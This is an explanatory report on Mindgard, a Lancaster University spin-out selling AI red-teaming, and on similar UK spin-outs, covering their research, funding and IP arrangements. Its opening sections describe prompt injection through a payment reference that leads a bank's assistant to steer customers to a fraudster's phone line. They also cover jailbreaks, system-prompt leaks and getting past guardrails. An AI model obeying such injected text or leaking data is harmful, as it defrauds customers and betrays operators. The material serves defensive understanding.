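# Mindgard and British university spin-outs that sell AI security red-teaming

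## What is AI red-teaming, and what is a university spin-out?

Mindgard is a British company that sells AI red-teaming software to firms that run AI systems. AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. Mindgard began in 2022 as a spin-out of Lancaster University and is now based in London, according to *Mindgard Ltd*, a short profile on the university's website. A spin-out is a company that sells products based on a university's research. The university usually holds shares in the company or licenses its intellectual property (IP) to it.

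### A bank's assistant and how it can fail

Suppose a bank puts a chat assistant in its mobile app. A customer asks why a card payment failed, and the assistant looks up the account and answers. The assistant looks like one thing to the customer, but the bank has joined several parts together to make it.

The core of the system is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. It writes answers by making this prediction repeatedly. The bank probably rents the model from an AI company and adds the rest itself. It writes the operator's instructions, about a page of text that goes into the model before every conversation, telling it to be polite, discuss only the logged-in customer's account and give no investment advice. It connects the model to data, here the account records and the bank's help pages. It may also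 connect tools, which are ordinary programs that the model's output can trigger, for example to freeze a card or send a letter. A model with tools is called an agent, because it can act as well as write. The bank can also add guardrails, which are filters meant to detect and block harmful messages to or from the model.

Each time a customer sends a message, the app combines the instructions, the relevant records and the message into one long text and feeds it to the model. This makes the app vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a fraudster could pay a customer one penny and write a sentence addressed to the assistant in the reference field. When the customer later asks for a summary of recent payments, the app copies the reference into the model's input, and the assistant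 ends its summary by urging the customer to ring a "security line" that the fraudster answers. The fraudster never has to log in to anything. The advice appears in the bank's app, under the bank's name, and the bank will probably have to answer for the loss. If the assistant can also send letters or move money, the fraudster may be able to use those powers too.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data and never as a command. A language model has no such separation between data and commands. It receives text and predicts the next piece, so prompt injection may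 never have a complete fix. David C advises limiting what a fooled system can do, and he passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. The bank's assistant, for example, should not be able to move money while it is reading payment references written by strangers. He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword an attack, and of any product whose seller claims that it will "stop" prompt injection. A bank that follows all of this advice still carries some risk, and red-teaming is one way to find out how much.

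A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its maker trained it, or its operator instructed it, to refuse. The attacker is usually the person typing. For example, a user might persuade a bank's AI assistant to explain how to pass stolen money through a chain of accounts, or to write abuse about a religious group, and then post a screenshot. No customer loses money, but the bank has helped a criminal or attracted bad press, and its regulator may ask why it released a system it could not control. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, because a single message can both override the bank's instructions and draw out forbidden content.

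An attacker can make the assistant leak data in more than one way. The assistant might reveal another customer's balance or the text of the bank's confidential instructions. In *What is a prompt injection attack?*, IBM, which sells AI software, describes how a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its own instructions. Revealing a balance is much worse for a bank, which owes its customers confidentiality and has duties under data protection law. A leak can also happen without an attack. If only a sentence in the operator's instructions keeps customers' records apart, an innocent question with a mistyped account number may be enough to cause one. A safer design puts the check in the lookup program, which returns only the logged-in customer's record, whatever the model requests.

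### Where red-teaming comes from

The "red" in "red team" comes from the colour of the enemy's pieces in war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue for Prussia and red for its opponent. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. After the attacks of September 2001, the American military made the practice more systematic, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Military red-teaming therefore included criticising plans before anyone acted on them, as well as staging mock attacks.

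Computer security adopted mainly the mock attack. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with the first such teams in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as intruders against classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The US standards body NIST now lists red-team exercises among its security controls and says they "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

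When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming". Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. Its definition covered the flaws and vulnerabilities that security engineers usually look for, but also "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and unforeseen behaviour. President Trump rescinded the order, but the wider meaning is still in use. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, a paper first posted in 2024, notes that red-teaming of generative AI often concerns the model's security and increasingly also means provoking the model into undesired or incorrect answers.

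People who do the work for a living also describe it in different ways. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, an interviewee who worked for an outsourcing firm spoke of "simulating adversarial hackers", while a risk manager compared the job to that of online content moderators. Feffer and colleagues found similar variation in six public exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, and others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The attackers included invited experts, crowd workers, conference visitors and, in some exercises, language models, a precursor of the automated tools that Mindgard and its competitors sell. The choice of attacker affected the findings. Crowd workers with little time kept trying the easiest attacks, and harder kinds could go untested. Feffer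 and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is a useful umbrella term, but that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

### Penetration tests, evaluations and red-team exercises

A bank that wants to test its AI assistant could ask for a penetration test. Security specialists try to break into agreed parts of the system, such as the app's login, the servers, and the connection between the assistant and the account database. They report the security holes they find, and the bank's engineers fix them.

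A model evaluation is more like an exam. Testers give the model a fixed set of inputs, say a thousand customer questions and two hundred requests it should refuse, and score the replies. Because the set stays the same, the bank can compare two models, or one model before and after an update. But an evaluation measures only what its designers thought of in advance.

A red-team exercise starts with an adversary and a goal, such as a fraudster who wants to see somebody else's balance, and lets the team choose how to reach it. The team might use the chat window, a payment reference, an uploaded document or a phone call to the bank's support staff. Feffer and colleagues similarly distinguish penetration testers, who look for vulnerabilities in a system, from red teams, who model an adversary and map the vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. They also cite a warning that red-teaming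 "is not an audit" and that staff who mistake it for one may share less about where the weak points are.

The AI industry does not keep these practices separate. In automated red-teaming, software generates the attacks, sends them and scores the replies, which puts it somewhere between an evaluation and a penetration test. Majumdar and colleagues think that much of what people now call AI red-teaming is structured testing like this, which security teams already know how to automate, and that it leaves out the older practice of questioning the plan. A red team in their sense would join the bank's project at the start and ask whether the assistant needs access to account records, which a scan of the finished product cannot determine. Their criticism is fair as an account of red-teaming's history, but a bank whose assistant is already live also needs the scan.

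In enterprise red-teaming, a firm buys tests to protect its own AI applications, data and customers. A bank with an AI assistant is a typical buyer. It pays for attacks on the assistant as configured with the bank's own instructions, records and tools, and it receives the findings.

Safety red-teaming tests whether an AI model could cause or assist serious harm to the public, whoever deploys it. Testers might check, for instance, whether a model would give real help to someone planning a biological attack. An example is Anthropic's examination of Claude 2 for national-security risks, one of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied.

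### What makes a company a spin-out

British universities report their spin-outs to the Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), whose definition appears in Research England's *Spin out Register Visioning Report* (2024). A spin-out is a firm set up mainly to commercialise intellectual property (IP) that university staff created, where the university owns the IP by law or by contract, the staff member has assigned it to the university, or significant university resources went into making it. IP here includes ideas, data, designs and software as well as patents. The register that HESA built on this work listed 2,307 spin-outs in September 2025, of which 1,695 were active, according to Research England's *Building on the UK’s first spin-out register*. Times Higher Education's *Slowdown in university spin-out creation ‘wake-up call’ for UK* (2026) reported 141 new spin-outs in the academic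 year 2024–25, down from a peak of 202 in 2020–21.

A university must own intellectual property (IP) before it can license it to a spin-out. Lancaster University's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2019), which took effect three years before Mindgard was founded, starts from British patent and copyright law, under which an employer owns what its employees create in the course of their work. The university gives up its copyright in articles, theses and books to the people who wrote them, but it keeps the rights to software. Students own their work by default but have to assign it to the university in certain cases, for example if they receive a stipend for the research or build on IP that staff created. These clauses matter in AI security because much of the valuable output is code, and doctoral students write a good deal of it.

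A Lancaster researcher who has made something saleable files a disclosure form, and university staff assess the invention with the researcher and decide how to commercialise it. The university can license the IP, which lets a company use it while the university keeps ownership, or assign it, which transfers ownership to the company. That company may be an existing business or a new one set up for the purpose, called a spin-out.

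The university's return depends on whether the technology is licensed or goes into a spin-out. Lancaster shares net licence revenue with the inventors, who receive all of the first £5,000, 80% of the part up to £100,000 and 70% of anything beyond. In a spin-out, the university and the inventors normally both take shares of the same class when the company forms, so later investment shrinks both holdings in proportion. If the university holds 10 of 100 shares and the founders 90, and an investor then buys 25 new ones, the university's holding falls from 10% to 8% and the founders' from 90% to 72%. Inventors who hold shares in the company do not also receive part of what the university earns from it. These are only the usual terms, and under its policy Lancaster considers each spin-out case by case.

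Nationally, universities now take smaller initial stakes in their spin-outs than they did. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts* (2026) puts the average at 16% in 2025, based on partial data, down from 25% in 2023. For software companies, the average was 17% over 2024 and 2025. A government-commissioned review had recommended 10% or less for these companies, arguing that software founders create most of the value after they leave the university. The averages exclude the roughly one-third of spin-outs in which the university held no shares.

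Whether a professor's company is a spin-out depends on whether it uses the university's IP. Suppose two professors of computer security each start a firm to test assistants like the bank's. One licenses the attack software that her research group wrote at her university, so her firm is a spin-out even if the university takes no shares. The other resigns, writes his own software and relies on his reputation. HESA would class his firm as a staff start-up, which its *HE-BCI record 2022/23* defines as a company that current or recent academic staff establish without using the university's IP. If his firm later acquires IP from the university and makes it central to the business, the draft guidance in HESA's *Spin-out Census* (2024) would class it as a spin-out and change its founding date to the day of the transfer. Spin-outs also vary in how much they depend on university IP. In a survey of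 620 founders for the UK government's *Independent Review of University Spin-outs*, 66% said they would not have formed their company without it, while almost a third would have started one regardless.

Definitions of a spin-out vary. HESA's draft of April 2024 excluded firms that took only skilled staff and physical research assets from a university, with no legally protectable IP. Research England's report five months later is looser, and counts know-how that the university licenses as confidential information, even if some of it exists only in an employee's memory. Some universities are stricter. York St John University's *IP Policy* defines a spin-out as a company that has received the university's IP and in which the university has had an equity interest. The third of British spin-outs with no university shareholding would not meet this definition.

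## How did Lancaster University research become Mindgard?

Peter Garraghan, the professor who founded Mindgard, traces the company to 2016, six years before it was founded, when he was running a research lab at Lancaster University. He told the start-up magazine Maddyness that he expected machine learning to become as common as operating systems, which would make it a target for hostile states, groups and individuals, and he doubted existing security tools would be adequate.

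### Research at Lancaster before 2022

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, most machine-learning systems did narrower jobs, such as sorting images or transcribing speech. They were already open to attacks that a virus scanner would not detect. An attacker can make an image classifier miscategorize a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to see. TechCrunch's *British university spinoff Mindgard protects companies from AI threats*, from December 2024, gives this as an example of what Mindgard's software tests for. An attacker can also steal a model by sending it many questions and training a copy on its answers, which researchers call model extraction.

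Garraghan's group, now called SEAL Lab, still works on both subjects. According to SEAL Lab's *Our Team*, the doctoral student Lewis Birch studies extraction and ways around guardrails, and William Hackett, another student, builds software that automates attacks on models. Garraghan told Maddyness that he and his colleagues spent four years on the early research and had a data centre inside the lab for their experiments. He told TechRound that they also built the first security tools for AI models, though whether they were the first depends on what counts as a tool.

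Lancaster University's profile of Mindgard, from about 2024, attributes the product to ten years of research and development in AI security, but counting from 2016 gives about eight years.

### Founding and first investors

Mindgard Ltd was incorporated on 20 May 2022, according to Companies House, the UK's register of companies. Its first directors were Garraghan and Neeraj Suri, also a professor at Lancaster University, and its registered office was in Morecambe, next to Lancaster. Garraghan kept his university post and told Maddyness that he spent the next two years doing two full-time jobs and constantly travelling to London to raise money.

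The third founder, Steve Street, ran the commercial side. He joined the board on 15 May 2023, a year after the company was incorporated, and three days later the company moved its registered office to Lime Street in the City of London. That year, Lancaster University described Garraghan as chief executive and chief technology officer, Suri as chief science officer, and Street as chief operating officer and chief revenue officer.

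Grants paid for much of the initial research, Garraghan told Maddyness. Lancaster's list of the company's supporters includes Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and the university, which drew on Higher Education Innovation Funding, a public grant that helps universities work with business. It also includes an Impact Acceleration Account, which is funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) that universities spend on moving research towards practical use. Lancaster didn't give the amounts. In 2023 Mindgard graduated from CyberASAP, a government-funded accelerator for academic cyber security projects.

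IQ Capital and Lakestar, two European venture capital firms, then invested £3m in a seed round, Mindgard's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. IQ Capital's *Mindgard raises £3m to bring security to AI* is dated 5 September 2023, but CompTrack, a website that republishes Companies House data, shows that Mindgard issued 813,975 shares on 18 August at £3.765 each, about £3.06m in total.

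Suri left the board on the same day, according to the officers' list at Companies House, and a company that acts for IQ Capital joined it. Lancaster's announcement of the round still called him a founder and chief science officer, so he may have kept that job for a while after leaving the board. TechCrunch reported that he was no longer with Mindgard by December 2024, but gave no reason.

### American investors and a new chief executive

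Mindgard raised $8m (£6.5m by BusinessCloud's conversion) in its second funding round in December 2024. The Boston firm .406 Ventures led the round, joined by new investors Atlantic Bridge and WillowTree Investments and existing investors IQ Capital and Lakestar. TechCrunch attributed the choice of an American lead investor to the number of potential customers in the United States. Greg Dracon, a partner at .406 Ventures, became a director of Mindgard on 17 December.

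At that point Mindgard's founder, Garraghan, was still both chief executive and chief technology officer. TechCrunch reported that the company had 15 staff and planned to have 20 to 25 by the end of 2025. The new head of marketing worked from Boston, but research, development and engineering were to stay in London.

The management changed within a year. Tom Axbey, an American, joined the board in April 2025. In July Mindgard announced his appointment and that of Aaron Portnoy as head of research and innovation. Portnoy came from the security industry, not a university. SecurityBrief UK's *Mindgard appoints industry veterans to lead AI security expansion* (2025) describes him as the architect and judge of the first six Pwn2Own contests, in which hackers win prizes for breaking into widely used products.

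James Brear became chief executive that autumn. He joined the board on 15 September 2025, according to Endole, another site that relays Companies House data, and Mindgard (2025) announced his appointment on 7 October. He had previously run Swimlane, which sells software for automating security work, and two other technology companies that larger buyers acquired. Garraghan became chief science officer, responsible for long-term research, and the company opened a US headquarters in Boston at the same time. Street resigned as a director on 3 October. Garraghan is the only one of the three founders listed among the executives in Mindgard's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*, the company's account of itself.

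By December 2025 Mindgard had five directors. Garraghan and the IQ Capital company remained from the British period, and the other three, Dracon, Axbey and Brear, were Americans living in the United States, which gave the board an American majority. Garraghan, the founder, had lost the top job but was still a large shareholder.

On 12 August 2026 Mindgard (2026) announced its third round, a $30m Series A, which is usually the first big round after the seed stage. Album VC, an American firm, led it, Karma Ventures joined, and .406 Ventures, Atlantic Bridge, IQ Capital and Lakestar invested again. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* gives the sum as £22.2m and ranks it among the largest Series A investments in a UK-based cyber security company. At the exchange rates in these announcements, the three rounds total nearly £32m, 70% of it from the Series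 A.

Mindgard remains an English company with a registered office in London, but sources differ on where it is headquartered. SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) lists both Boston and London, while Gartner's software directory entry, *Mindgard Platform*, lists only Boston.

It is harder to establish where Mindgard's engineers work. The company has a vice-president of engineering, Sasha Polishchuk, and intends to spend part of the $30m on the engineering team, but it did not say where the team is based when it announced Brear's appointment or the Series A. In October 2025 it planned to hire in Boston "across key functions", which could include engineering. At least some of the technical staff have a base in Lancaster, because Birch and Hackett are Mindgard engineers as well as doctoral students. The best evidence for London is still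 the December 2024 plan, which Mindgard made before it had an American chief executive and a new funding round almost four times as large.

### Accounts and shareholders

Mindgard was still tiny in 2024, according to its accounts. It ended the year with £7.01m in the bank, most of it from the December round, and net assets of £6.86m. It had 11 employees, up from five in 2023. TechCrunch's figure of 15 is probably different because British accounts normally report an average over the year. If all of the £6.5m had arrived by 31 December, Mindgard spent about £1.9m more during 2024 than it took in from customers and other sources.

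These accounts omit sales, as the law allows for small companies, so outsiders cannot check Mindgard's claims about demand against its revenue. The next accounts will cover the 13 months to 31 January 2026 and are due by 31 October 2026. On 10 October 2025, Mindgard registered two charges, which give a creditor a claim on a company's assets. Four charges were outstanding by June 2026, which suggests that it has arranged loans as well as selling shares.

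CompTrack's copy of the register from June 2026 shows 20 shareholders and gives percentages for two of them, Garraghan with 24.7% and .406 Ventures with 17.3%. CompTrack's page is not fully reliable, because it also contains revenue figures that cannot belong to a company of this size, but its balance-sheet totals match Endole's. Both percentages predate the Series A, and the new shares will have reduced Garraghan's stake unless he bought some himself.

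Neither copy shows Lancaster's shareholding. A British company must normally declare on the register anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, and Mindgard has declared only its three founders, of whom Suri and Street dropped off the list in 2023. The university therefore probably holds 25% or less, and it may hold nothing, since it does not apply its usual terms to every spin-out.

It is also unclear whether IQ Capital still holds shares in Mindgard. IQ Capital's *Mindgard*, an entry in the firm's list of investments, marks the company as "exited", which normally means that an investor has sold its holding. Yet Mindgard and Lancaster both name IQ Capital as a participant in the round of August 2026, and its nominee was still a director in December 2025. The label could be a mistake, or IQ Capital could have sold its shares after the round closed or some of them during it. IQ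 Capital gives no explanation. The announcements of the round are better evidence than the label, because the entry also describes Garraghan as chief executive, so at least part of it predates October 2025. An up-to-date list of shareholders would settle the question.

### Claims about customers

Mindgard has claimed impressive customers since its first funding round without naming them in its announcements. In 2023, when the company had about five employees, Garraghan said that "key intelligence organisations around the world" were using the product, but he did not identify any. Intelligence agencies rarely discuss their suppliers, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the claim, which still rests on his word.

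In October 2025 Brear said that elite security teams at Fortune 500 companies had "battle-tested" the product. The August 2026 announcement went further, describing deployment in "a large number of the Fortune 2000", a loose label for the world's biggest firms, since the well-known list of 2,000 companies is compiled by Forbes. Lancaster and SiliconANGLE both reduced this to "a number of" companies. Mindgard's own timeline is more modest, listing its 2026 achievement as securing "Fortune 500 design partners", meaning early customers who help to shape a product, often on favourable terms. Some of the biggest buyers may therefore have been trying out the software, not yet relying on it across their business.

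The company has also published case studies without naming the customers. Mindgard's *Applying an Attacker's Mindset to Secure AI Systems* describes work for an international development and financial institution that wanted tests to imitate a real attacker's persistence. Mindgard reports that it found ways around the institution's guardrails that single test messages had missed, but it does not say how many flaws it found or quote the customer. Other studies cover a biopharmaceutical company, a semiconductor manufacturer and an American insurance broker that uses nine text-based AI models. Mindgard says the broker cut its testing cycles from weeks to hours. The details are specific enough to suggest that the customers are real, but readers cannot check them with anyone outside Mindgard.

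Kristjan Laanemaa of Karma Ventures, which invested in the Series A, said some of the most demanding large enterprises rely on the product. He may well have spoken to customers before investing, but he has a financial reason to praise the company.

Four anonymous reviewers rated Mindgard between March and June 2026 on Gartner, a research firm that collects reviews of business software. These reviews are the closest thing to user testimony. Two gave four stars out of five and two gave three. Two reviewers said their employers had revenue of more than $1bn. One of these, in healthcare and biotech, wrote that it was "very early days" for this kind of product and complained of the limited range of models. The other found the setup difficult and slow. The most enthusiastic review is the least convincing, because it praises protection against malware and ransomware, which has little to do with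 testing AI systems. Four reviews are too few to show much about the software's quality. They are evidence that some organisations have used it, but they do not confirm that many of the world's biggest firms have.

### What still connects Mindgard to Lancaster

Garraghan is the main connection between Lancaster and Mindgard. In November 2026, Business News This Week's *Mindgard Announces Enhanced Guardian Agent Support* described him as still a professor at Lancaster, as well as Mindgard's founder and chief science officer. He also heads SEAL Lab. Birch is a founding engineer at Mindgard, and Hackett is a founding machine-learning engineer. Papers the three write together are the work of both a university group and a company's staff.

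The company may also have a claim on the work of other students. Garraghan told TechCrunch in December 2024 that Mindgard would automatically own the IP from 18 additional doctoral researchers over the next few years, and that no other company in the world had such a deal. Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security* and its later announcement don't mention the arrangement, so the claim comes only from Garraghan. Because Lancaster's students own their work by default, such a deal would need each student's agreement, or funding with a clause assigning the IP.

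The figure of 18 is also larger than the lab, so it must include people elsewhere in the university or students who had yet to arrive. SEAL Lab has 13 people, counting Garraghan, his co-director, one postdoctoral researcher and ten doctoral students. Five of the students describe AI security as their subject, while others work on energy use, computer networks or the cost of running AI agents. These numbers make it hard to accept Mindgard's description of its academic base as "the world's largest AI security lab".

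These ties give Mindgard a supply of research and recruits, and the reputation of a university that the National Cyber Security Centre recognises as a centre of excellence. Karma Ventures cited the "defensible research moat" as one reason it invested. A small company could not easily pay for several years of open-ended research, but at Lancaster doctoral students do much of it, and others pay at least part of their costs.

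Lancaster gains a success story, jobs for its students and possibly a shareholding. Jessica Wenmouth, its head of research commercialisation, called the company a "perfect showcase" for the university's contribution to the government's plans for technology, and spoke of companies that could grow in the UK. In 2024 her colleague Simon Cook welcomed an earlier funding round as good news for the North West of England. The benefit to the region is less clear, because Mindgard moved its registered office from Morecambe to London within a year and its most visible expansion since has been in Boston. Lancaster's announcements are weak evidence of Mindgard's quality, because they repeat much of the company's own wording and the university benefits from its success.

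The same ties create conflicts of interest. If a doctoral student discovers a new way past a commercial guardrail, the student will want to publish it, since a doctorate depends on original work. Mindgard may prefer to add the attack to its product before competitors learn of it, and the guardrail's maker needs time to fix the flaw. Garraghan, as head of the lab, has a say in the student's research and also has a large personal stake in the company that could profit from it. Even prompt publication can help the company, because evidence that guardrails fail gives customers a reason to buy tests.

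Garraghan told TechRound that he struggled early on to balance research with building the company, and that the two roles help each other but also involve "push and pull". According to SEAL Lab, governments regularly consult him on AI security, and they need to know that he owns shares in a company that sells it. None of this is evidence of misconduct, and many academic founders are in the same position.

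Universities can reduce the risk by giving students a supervisor with no stake in the company, requiring authors to declare their interests, and letting students refuse company work without harm to their degree. SEAL Lab's page lists no Mindgard post for its co-director, Zhengxin Yu, who could be that supervisor. When it announced the three funding rounds, Lancaster did not say which of these protections apply to Garraghan's students.

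## Which other British university spin-outs test AI systems?

Other British universities have produced companies that test AI systems, but few attack those systems as Mindgard does. CybPass, from the University of Sheffield, comes closest. Safe Intelligence, from Imperial College London, started by proving mathematically how a model behaves, and added security tests for language-model applications in 2026. Trismik, from Cambridge, measures how accurate, biased or toxic a language model is. Two researchers at University College London started Holistic AI, which sells red-teaming but does not call itself a spin-out.

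### Formal verification at Safe Intelligence

Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial, launched Safe Intelligence in 2021 and is its chief technology officer, according to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*. Its chief executive, Steven Willmott, earlier founded the software company 3scale. Amadeus Capital Partners led Safe Intelligence's £4.15m seed round, according to UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m* (2025).

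Safe Intelligence's original product uses formal verification, which means proving that a system behaves as required for every input in a stated range, whereas ordinary testing checks one input at a time. Silverman gives the example of an AI autopilot landing an aircraft. A test might use the light of one sunset, while the company's platform covers all the changes of light that a sunset could produce.

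A small example shows how a proof can cover untested cases. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a simple model that takes an applicant's income and debt, in thousands of pounds. The model calculates a surplus, which is income minus debt, and a penalty, which is twice the debt minus the income, or zero if that is negative. The score is the surplus minus the penalty, and the bank lends if the score is at least 15. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 has a surplus of 20 and no penalty, so the bank lends.

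The bank wants to know whether errors of up to 2 in each figure on the form could reverse that decision. A tester could try an income of 29 with a debt of 11, which scores 18, and then a few hundred other pairs, but could not try every pair. A verifier calculates with ranges. The income is between 28 and 32 and the debt is between 8 and 12, so the surplus is at least 28 − 12 = 16. The penalty is always zero, because twice the debt minus the income is never more than 24 − 28 = −4. The score therefore never falls below 16, which proves that errors of up to 2 cannot reverse the decision. If the errors can reach 3, an income of 27 with a debt of 13 scores only 14, and the verifier can show the bank that this case fails.

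Neural networks repeat steps like these millions of times, and the estimated ranges tend to grow wider than the true ones. Suppose another lending model adds half the debt back to the surplus. With errors of up to 2, the surplus is at least 16 and half the debt is at least 4. Adding these gives an estimated minimum of 20. But the surplus is lowest when the debt is 12, and half the debt is lowest when the debt is 8. No applicant can have both debts at once, so the true minimum is 22. If the bank required 21, every result would meet the requirement, but the rough calculation would fail to prove it. Researchers in this field spend much of their effort on tightening such estimates without making the calculation too slow to run.

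Safe Intelligence's tools work on neural networks and decision trees that handle images or data in tables, such as loan applications. The company says it has validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. One of the company's methods, H²V, checks whether a classifier still works when someone rotates, resizes or shifts the picture. It uses a Hölder bound, which limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. In the simplest case, suppose the right answer's lead over the wrong one cannot shrink by more than 4 points per degree of rotation, and the lead is at least 3 points at every whole degree. Every angle is within half a degree of a tested one, so the lead never drops below 1 point. The guarantee fails if the limit is wrong, and AI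 Engineer notes that the method is provably sound only under specified conditions.

A proof also covers only the changes that someone has described. If a road-sign classifier provably tolerates rotation, it may still misread a sign with a sticker on it. This makes proofs much harder for language than for images, because it is hard to define a range of harmless changes to text. Turning a photograph by one degree leaves its subject alone, but adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Willmott adds in *Spec27* that, in practice, language models and the set of possible inputs are enormous, and testers often have no access to the model itself.

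At the time of its seed round, Safe Intelligence planned to extend its tools to language models but had not yet done so, Silicon Canals reported. In 2026 it released Spec27, which tests language-model applications and agents without formal verification. In the talk *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet*, Willmott (2026) explained that the company does not have its customers' language models, so it generates test cases and sends them in from outside. Safe Intelligence therefore still formally verifies only image and tabular models, and Spec27 customers get test results, which are weaker evidence than a proof.

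A Spec27 customer first writes a specification of what its agent should do. This can include sample questions and answers, rules such as never giving a discount above 10%, the company's own vocabulary, what different users may do, and how many typing errors the agent should tolerate. The software then varies the inputs within those limits. It uses the same specification for security tests, because an agent is most likely to answer requests about the subjects it was built for and has the most power to act on them. An attack on a bank's assistant, for example, is more likely to succeed if it involves payments than if it involves an unrelated subject.

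Willmott also warned that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak, since it may understand a disguised request that a weaker model would not. He admitted that it is "pretty hard" to be sure an agent never breaks a rule. Spec27's security tests are a form of attack testing, but they are only part of the product, which was still in early access in 2026.

### Adaptive testing at Trismik

Trismik grew out of the lab of Nigel Collier, a Cambridge professor who studies how computers process language. It sells software for evaluating language models. Its method comes partly from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities, and works like a computerised exam that chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

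This kind of exam saves time because some questions are more informative than others. In the simplest psychometric model, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a language model has a 50% chance of getting right gives 0.25, while one it has a 95% chance of getting right gives 0.0475. Five questions of the first kind can therefore measure the language model's ability about as precisely as 26 of the second.

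*Helping AI engineers evaluate generative models up to 180x faster*, an article by the University of Cambridge's commercialisation arm, Cambridge Enterprise, describes one test by Trismik. The company cut the time needed to evaluate a small Llama model on MMLU Pro, a standard exam for language models, from over 25 minutes to 26 seconds. That is roughly 58 times faster, well below the 180 in the headline, though Cambridge Enterprise expects larger savings on larger models. This helps developers who want to repeat an evaluation after every change.

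Trismik's software scores models on qualities such as factuality, bias and toxicity. Quested (2025), in *University of Cambridge spinout Trismik raises funding to target market worth billions*, called it an "adversarial platform", but the rest of the article describes evaluation. An adaptive exam selects the questions that best reveal a model's general level, but a model with an excellent average can still have an input that makes it fail, which is what an attacker looks for. A bank could sensibly use Trismik to choose between two models and then pay someone else to attack the assistant it builds.

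Penningtons Manches Cooper, the law firm that advised on the spin-out, said Twinpath Ventures led Trismik's first investment round, which it put at £2m. In the same announcement, Trismik's chief executive, Rebekka Mikkola, put the figure at £2.2m. The announcement does not explain the difference.

### Attack testing at CybPass

CybPass began with a product much closer to Mindgard's. Innovate UK Business Connect's *CybPass* describes the original project as automated penetration testing for AI, first aimed at financial firms that use AI to detect fraud or trade shares. The team said a manual test took at least 15 days and cost at least $7,000. The project drew on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, and a public list of the ten main risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security group.

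The company has since moved towards cars, aircraft and robots, and now calls its field AI assurance, which means producing evidence that a system meets its safety and security requirements. It still sells attack testing. Deeptech Labs' *Cybpass* lists three AI agents in the company's product, one each for threat analysis, penetration testing and compliance. The customers are probably engineering teams that must satisfy a regulator and so need documents as well as a list of flaws.

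These documents take a lot of work. A team at Coventry University, which is automating a similar analysis for ordinary vehicle electronics, says that engineers can spend hundreds of hours on each control unit in a car. PingChen Lin, CybPass's chief executive, argues that AI makes this harder because the standards were written for software that stays the same, and companies keep updating their AI models. If a carmaker retrains the model that recognises pedestrians, last year's test results no longer apply to the car on the road. CybPass proposes to repeat the analysis and the attacks automatically after each change.

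Lin told IT Security Guru's *Next Gen Spotlights* (2026) that he founded CybPass at 23 and that it was Sheffield's first cyber security spin-out. He described customers in Europe, Asia and the US, but his goal for the next 12 months was to sign paid pilots consistently and turn them into longer contracts, which suggests the company is still finding out whether its product will sell. CybPass has not named the firms running the pilots or said how much money it has raised, and Deeptech Labs lists it as looking for investors.

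### The CyberASAP accelerator

CybPass and Mindgard both went through the Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds and Innovate UK runs. Its participants are academics with a research idea but usually no company.

The programme has two phases. In the first, which lasts several months, each team works out who would buy its product and why, and checks the answer with possible customers. Teams that do well enter the second phase and receive money to build a proof of concept, which they then show to investors at a Demo Day in London. Lin said his team learned to explain its idea in the first phase, and to run sales meetings and pitch for money in the second.

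IT Security Guru's *UK Government-Backed Cyber Security Programme Alumni Raise £47.4m in Follow-On Investment* (2026) reported CyberASAP's results over the nine years to February 2026. Over 200 projects had taken part, 114 had graduated, and participants had formed 42 companies. They had raised £47.4m after leaving the programme, 68% of it from private investors. Larger companies had bought three of the businesses, including Graphic Fuzz, which Google bought. Innovate UK Business Connect's *CyberASAP Demo Day 2026* (2026), from the same month, lists 113 graduates, so the figures are slightly uncertain.

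Emma Fadlon, the programme's co-director, called the results "a near four-to-one return on public funding". Her ratio compares the money that participants raised, not profits or tax receipts, with the government's spending, which must have been about £12m. Private investors supplied about £32m of the total. If the rest came from grants and other public sources, the ratio falls to roughly 2.7 to one. Some of the teams would have raised money without the programme, though Lin doubts that CybPass would have developed in the same way.

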